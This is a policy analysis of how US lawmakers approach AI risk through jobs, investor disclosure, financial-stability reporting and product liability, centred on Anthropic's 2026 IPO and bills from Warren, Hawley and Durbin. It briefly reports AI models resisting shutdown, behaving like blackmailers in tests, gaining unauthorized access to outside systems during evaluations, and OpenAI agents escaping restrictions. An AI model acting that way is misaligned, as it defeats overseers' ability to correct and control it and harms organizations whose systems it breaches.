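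Speeches on AI and work are still a small share of all speeches in parliaments, but they rose from about 0.2% in 2023 to nearly 0.6% in early 2026.

### Whether concern about jobs leads to concern about extinction

A member of Congress who first worries about layoffs might go on to ask what else such capable systems could do, or might decide that jobs are the real problem and extinction is a distraction. No known study has tracked members to see which is more common, but there are some clues in who sponsored the bills.

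The two concerns can coexist, since at least five of the 15 lead sponsors of the main proposals on catastrophic risk (Hawley, Sanders, Casar, Obernolte and Trahan) have also backed a jobs measure. For Sanders and Casar, the jobs proposals came first. Sanders published his staff's report eleven months before he announced the ban on superintelligence, and Casar introduced his token tax four weeks before that announcement. Hawley, however, proposed testing AI for loss of control before he proposed counting layoffs. The order may mean little, since OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions in July 2026 and gave all of them a new reason to worry. Members who take a strong interest in AI also tend to sponsor bills on several aspects of it.

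Some safety advocates use concern about jobs to raise the wider subject of AI risk. ARI, an advocacy group that presses for rules on frontier models, published a paper on AI and the workforce in 2025 that found mixed evidence of harm. Its president, Brad Carson, endorsed Banks's bill, according to FedScoop. Working on jobs gives the group a reason to meet Republican offices that might not discuss extinction. But Banks, Husted, Marshall and Budd are not among the lead sponsors of the main safety proposals, so there is no sign yet that cooperation on jobs has led them to work on AI safety more broadly.

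The Sanders report presents evidence of other AI dangers as part of its case about jobs. In a table of layoffs and executive pay, it quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta saying that the company's AI systems had begun to improve themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight". It also warns that software engineers are creating replacements that could create replacements of their own, which it treats as a threat to employment. People who fear losing control of AI would consider these two passages the most alarming in the report.

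The remedies can also work against each other. Retraining programs are based on the assumption that companies will keep adopting AI, so a pause in AI development would remove some of the need for them. If the government came to depend on a token tax to fund jobs in child care and housing, a pause would also threaten that income. Sanders's wealth fund would make every American a part-owner of three AI companies, whose shares would probably lose much of their value if Congress also passed his ban.

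## Investors and liability in letters, filings and bills

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and the price closed 17% higher that day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). The sale gave members of Congress who usually deal with banks and savings a reason to ask about AI safety. They and their allies often talk about holding investors or the industry accountable, and this can mean any of three demands.

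| Demand | Main vehicle | Who would have to do something | Direct effect on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell investors the risks | Existing securities law | A company that sells shares | Puts some safety failures on the public record |
| Don't make taxpayers cover investors' losses | AI Bubble Transparency Act | Banks, insurers and funds | None |
| Make those who profit from AI pay for the harm it does | AI LEAD Act | AI developers and some companies that use their systems | A financial reason to prevent harm |

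The demands can conflict. Pension funds own shares in AI companies, so making shareholders pay for the harm AI does would put part of the cost on retirees, whom the other two demands are meant to protect.

### Why Anthropic warned its own investors

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, in an initial public offering (IPO), it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that describes the important risks to the investment. If the statement omits a risk or misleads investors about one, people who bought the shares can sue for their losses. The SEC checks the disclosures but does not decide whether the shares are a good investment or the company's products are safe.

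Companies therefore list almost everything that could go wrong. The IPO expert Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common, but the one in Anthropic's filing of October 26 is unusually long. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that risks fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's.

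In the filing's most quoted sentence, Anthropic says that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards, but it doesn't say whether it agrees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thinks it plays down the danger. Some Anthropic researchers had been much blunter about the danger in September.

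Anthropic was more specific in other passages, writing that its models had shown "attempts to resist shutdown" and "behavior resembling blackmail" in tests. Four models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The company also warned that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", now that its models contribute to its research. These passages could be more useful to a congressional committee than the sentence about humanity, because the committee can ask when each incident happened, who noticed it and what the company changed.

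The filing also weakens the argument, which several House Republicans made in September, that AI executives exaggerate the danger for their own benefit. A company has little to gain from frightening potential investors. But warning too much protects it from lawsuits, so the length of the list is poor evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks any of these harms are.

Investors bought the shares anyway, but they may still have believed the warning. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had raised the question of how lawyers would handle such a risk. Normally an investor who hears of a danger pays less or buys something safer. But no investment would be worth anything after human extinction, so even an investor who believes the warning has little financial reason to act on it. Disclosure works better for smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack that ruins one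 company but not its rivals.

The law also leaves out everyone who isn't buying shares. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that AI needs a second prospectus covering the risks to the public. Some bills would require developers to produce safety reports, which are close to such a prospectus.

### The letters from Moreno and Warren

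Two senators from opposite parties wrote to Anthropic about selling shares while warning of catastrophe.

Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on October 5, three weeks before the filing became public. *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) quotes the letter, in which Moreno said he could not understand how Amodei could ask Americans to invest while warning that "your product could ultimately lead to their extinction". He cited Jacob Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade, and Amodei's own estimate of a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Moreno thought these statements showed an "instinct to wreak havoc" on public debate, and he wanted Amodei to talk about national security instead.

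Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Amodei on October 27, the day after the filing. She wanted the risks to get "greater scrutiny" before ordinary savers' money became tied up with them, according to Direct Message News. As 杨 reports, she asked:

- whether Anthropic's safety controls were keeping up with what its models could do;
- how raising money from the public would affect the risks;
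- how the company's investors, computing suppliers and customers overlapped;
- what spending it had committed to and could not cancel;
- how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to it.

The first two questions concern safety and the other three concern money. She wanted answers by November 3, before the shares went on sale.

Both senators spoke up for ordinary savers, but they made different arguments. Warren questioned the sale because of the warnings. Moreno questioned the warnings themselves, and gave the sale as a reason. Anthropic could not have followed Moreno's advice completely. It could have given fewer alarming interviews, but investors might later have sued if it had left a risk it considered important out of the filing.

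Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply to either senator. Warren issued a statement on the IPO on November 18, according to Targeted News Service, and complained in a post the same day that the company "fails to answer for" the threats to retirement savings and the financial system. That suggests she was dissatisfied, but she may still have received a private reply. Securities law restricts what a company can say publicly while it is selling shares, which may have discouraged a public one. As far as is known, her letter did not delay the sale.

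Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, got a quicker response. He asked Anthropic in mid-October 2026 to pause its IPO over safety concerns, and the company was in contact with him within days, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). Levine oversees public pension funds, which are among the largest buyers of shares. Anthropic may have had more to lose by ignoring a possible investor than by ignoring a senator in the minority.

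### Warren's case against a bailout

Warren was worried about AI finance a year before Anthropic's IPO. In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the federal government could "backstop" the company's investments in data centers, meaning it would cover some of the losses if the investments failed. OpenAI soon tried to take this back. Two weeks later, in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Presses Trump Administration on Plans to Prop Up OpenAI* (2025), Warren asked two White House officials whether they planned to support AI companies with public money.

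She set out the full argument on January 22, 2026, in a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. Three other Democrats signed it, Richard Blumenthal, Chris Van Hollen and Tina Smith, according to FindKnowDo's *Senate Democrats Demand Investigation into AI Debt Risks*. The argument goes as follows:

1. Technology companies are expected to spend nearly $3 trillion on data centers by 2028, but they can pay only about $1.4 trillion of it from their own funds.
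2. They will borrow or raise most of the rest from outside investors, and much of it will come from private credit funds, which lend money outside the banking system and disclose little.
3. AI earns too little to repay the debt. The industry spent about $400 billion in 2025 and took in perhaps $60 billion.
4. If revenue does not rise quickly, the weakest borrowers will default, most likely companies such as CoreWeave that do little except rent out computing power.
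5. Banks, insurers and pension funds will then lose money on loans whose size regulators do not know, and will lend less to everyone else.

The danger is harder to see partly because some of the debt stays off companies' balance sheets. Meta, for example, set up a separate company with the investment firm Blue Owl to build a data center called Hyperion. That company raised nearly $30 billion, mostly in debt, which Meta's rent will repay but which does not appear on Meta's balance sheet. Circular deals also hide the danger. The chip maker Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave, CoreWeave buys Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia has promised to pay for computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell. Each company's sales therefore depend partly on the other's money and overstate demand from outside customers.

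The letter asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that Bessent chairs, to investigate. The Treasury did not confirm that it would.

Warren added the political argument in an April 22 speech, reproduced in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Remarks at Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Event* (2026). She compared AI with the mortgage boom that ended in 2008, when Congress approved $700 billion for Wall Street and "homeowners got pretty much nothing". She said AI companies were already "lining up for a handout". She wanted Congress to prepare reforms before a crash, because the one major structural reform to come out of the 2008 crisis, a consumer finance agency, already had supporters when the crisis began. AI safety bills followed a similar pattern in September 2026, when members turned mostly to proposals they had already written.

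Some of her figures should be treated with caution. She said in April that the industry had earned $20 billion in 2025, about 1% of the roughly $2 trillion a year it would need by 2030. In her January letter, she had given about $60 billion for the industry and $20 billion for OpenAI alone. The January figure for the industry is still only about 3% of what it would need. Revenue has also grown quickly since then. Moreno wrote in his letter that Anthropic was likely worth close to $2 trillion, or 42 times its revenue, which implies that the company alone was earning about $48 billion a year by October.

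### What the AI Bubble Transparency Act would collect

On June 11, 2026, Warren and Blumenthal introduced a bill (S. 4743) that would require the Treasury to do what the January letter had requested. The *AI Bubble Transparency Act* (U.S. Senate) would give the Office of Financial Research, a data-gathering office within the Treasury, 180 days to order banks, insurers, private credit funds and other financial companies to report how much they have lent to AI-related companies or invested in them. The reports would include investments in chip makers, data centers, cloud providers and developers of AI models.

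For each loan or bond, a lender would report the borrower's name, the amount, the interest rate, the term and the collateral. The lender would also report the borrower's revenue and total debt, including debt kept off the borrower's balance sheet. An insurer that owned some of the Hyperion debt would have to report it, and regulators could add up how much of that debt the financial system held.

The office could choose to exempt small financial companies, including banks with less than $10 billion in assets, and any financial company with less than $500 million at stake in AI. It could use its existing legal powers against companies that refused to report.

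Within a year of the bill becoming law, the oversight council would publish a report on how a fall in the value of AI investments could spread. It would also recommend policies to regulators and Congress. The senior members of both parties on the House and Senate financial committees would receive the unredacted data.

The bill does not ban bailouts or include the reforms in Warren's April speech, such as tighter limits on Wall Street, a new digital regulator and higher taxes on large technology companies. It also does not address how AI systems behave. The supporters quoted in *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) talk about debt, working families' savings and the crashes of 1929 and 2008.

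#### The case against the bill

One objection is that the government can already do this. The January letter asked the Treasury to use existing powers to compel data, so the bill would mainly require what is now optional. It would also rely on officials who had shown no interest in doing this. Bessent's council would write the report, and the report's recommendations would not bind anyone.

The bill's definition of AI exposure is also broad. A bank that lends to Microsoft would have to report the loan even if Microsoft spent the money on something unrelated to AI, because Microsoft is a large cloud provider. The reported total could make banks look far more dependent on AI than they are. If the unredacted data leaked, investors could learn which lender had the most at stake and rush to withdraw their money from it.

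Another objection is that the alarm is exaggerated. Mowshowitz calculates from Anthropic's filing that the company had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, which is unlike a company about to default. But Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, points to nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, most of them stretching into the 2030s, and to 2026 results that nobody had formally audited. With the money from the IPO, Anthropic could pay about a quarter of those commitments from cash, so it depends on continued growth for the rest. Mills notes that Anthropic's customers can cut their usage fairly quickly, while some of its own contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand. Both sides are guessing how much the lenders could lose, which is a reason to collect the data.

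#### Republicans, bailouts and AI finance

In public, the two parties sound alike on bailouts. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in November 2025 that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", because other developers would replace any that failed. Warren, however, thinks the government would feel forced to rescue the lenders, even if it were willing to let an AI company fail.

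The 2008 financial crisis shows why such promises are hard to keep. The House rejected the Wall Street bailout on the first vote, with most Republicans opposed. Share prices plunged, and the House passed a revised version four days later, though most Republicans still voted no. The Trump administration has also invested public money in companies it considers strategic, including taking a stake of nearly 10% in the chip maker Intel in August 2025. A promise made while AI shares are rising is therefore weak evidence of what either party would do in a crash.

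Republicans are less likely to agree with Warren about collecting the data. Her bill had no Republican sponsor when she introduced it, and in 2025 the Banking Committee's Republicans tried to cut funding for the office that would carry it out. There is no known count of Republican members who worry about AI debt, so the lack of a sponsor may reflect distrust of Warren or of new reporting rules more than confidence in AI finance.

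### The AI LEAD Act and product liability

Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 30, 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, so that people could sue over harm from them much as they sue over a faulty car. Hawley asks why AI should be treated differently when parents can sue the maker of a defective toy (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025).

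The classification matters because courts have not settled whether software is a product. If it is a service or a form of speech, an injured person may have to prove that the company was careless, or may have no claim at all. Under product liability, the person can win by showing that the design was defective or that the maker failed to warn of a danger. The bill would let people sue developers on these grounds. It would also let them sue a company that deploys an AI system if that company substantially changed or misused it.

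Some lawsuits are going ahead without the bill. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death. According to a post by Bernie Sanders reproduced by Direct Message News, by mid-November 2026 California was suing OpenAI, accusing it of endangering the public by knowingly building models without safeguards. A federal law would give people in every state a similar right to sue.

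#### Why investors don't pay

No major AI liability bill in this Congress, including the AI LEAD Act, would make investors liable. The closest is the Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence, which would make it a crime to fund a banned system but would not compensate victims.

Under limited liability, shareholders can normally lose no more than they paid for their shares. Someone who bought 100 Anthropic shares at the offer price can lose at most $8,300, even if the company causes billions of dollars of damage. Courts make exceptions when owners use a company as a front for fraud or treat its money as their own, but they almost never apply these exceptions to people who buy shares on a stock exchange.

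Liability can still influence investors through the share price. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told senators in 2024 that AI companies are under "enormous pressure" to move fast, beat competitors and raise money from investors. She asked Congress to clarify who is liable when AI causes harm. *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety* (2024) describes this as a way to counterbalance the rewards investors offer companies that take risks.

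Suppose a company can earn an extra $1 billion by releasing a model early, but doing so has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of harm to other people. The expected harm is $2 billion.

- Without liability, the company gains $1 billion on average, so its shareholders prefer the early release.
- With full liability, it loses $1 billion on average, so they prefer to wait.
- If the company has only $50 billion to pay with, its expected cost is just $0.5 billion, and the early release is profitable again.

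Liability is therefore weakest for the largest disasters, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Legal scholars have proposed ways around this. Gabriel Weil, for example, would let courts award extra damages when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, and would require developers to carry insurance. Congress could also make shareholders liable for more than they invested. Until the 1930s, American bank shareholders could lose up to twice the face value of their shares when a bank failed. A similar rule for AI companies would give investors a strong reason to care about safety, but pension funds that had no say in how the company was run would also have to pay.

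Shareholders may have little say at Anthropic. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against its stated mission, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Mowshowitz adds that a special class of share lets the founders largely run the company, which reduces the pressure investors can apply through votes. A falling share price would still make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and keep staff, and the company tells investors in the filing that its success depends on building the best models.

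Unlike Warren's bill, the AI LEAD Act has a Republican sponsor, Hawley, which gives it a political advantage. Hawley also supports federal testing for loss of control, so he connects ordinary lawsuits with catastrophic risk more directly than most members do. In public, though, he and Durbin argue for the bill mostly by talking about children and chatbots. Durbin is retiring in January 2027, so Hawley will need another Democratic partner to reintroduce the bill.

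### A new committee with other priorities

Safety concerns raised as investor issues can reach another committee, Senate Banking. Warren is in line to chair it in January, when she could question Amodei, Bessent and the head of the SEC at hearings. The committee already works on AI through export controls, and at a hearing on June 11 its Democrats called for action on a bipartisan bill to keep advanced chips from China, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). Its Republicans in this Congress include Mike Rounds, Katie Britt and Jim Banks, who have all sponsored AI bills, as well as Moreno. But the committee's laws concern banks, markets and exports, so it can ask whether Anthropic told investors the truth about its safety controls more easily than it can decide what those controls should be.

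The new allies mostly care about issues other than AI safety. Groups that campaign for tighter financial rules support the AI Bubble Transparency Act because they fear another financial crisis like the one in 2008. Levine raised safety directly, but Scherer wanted the SEC to block the IPO because of the company's finances. Sacks wants faster AI development, but he also wanted the IPO paused until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. All three opposed the IPO going ahead as planned, but they would probably disagree about almost any safety law.

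Warren's record suggests that much of her argument would apply to any risky company. In June she asked the SEC to delay SpaceX's IPO because of the company's valuation, its governance and the danger to small investors, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Calls on SEC to Delay SpaceX IPO* (2026). Her October letter to Amodei did raise questions about AI safety along with financial ones, and her November post urged Congress to adopt safeguards on advanced AI quickly. But the only bill she had introduced on AI finance dealt with debt and would collect no information about safety.

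The most useful result for safety may come from ordinary securities law. As a listed company, Anthropic has to publish regular reports and update its account of the risks. If it told investors that its safeguards were working while hiding a serious failure, shareholders could sue and the SEC could investigate. Neither requires a new act of Congress, but both would protect investors rather than the people a failure might injure.

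The listing may also make stricter laws harder to pass. A long pause in AI development would probably reduce the value of Anthropic's shares, and pension funds and small investors can now own them. Members of Congress who support a pause may have to defend it to constituents whose retirement savings would shrink.
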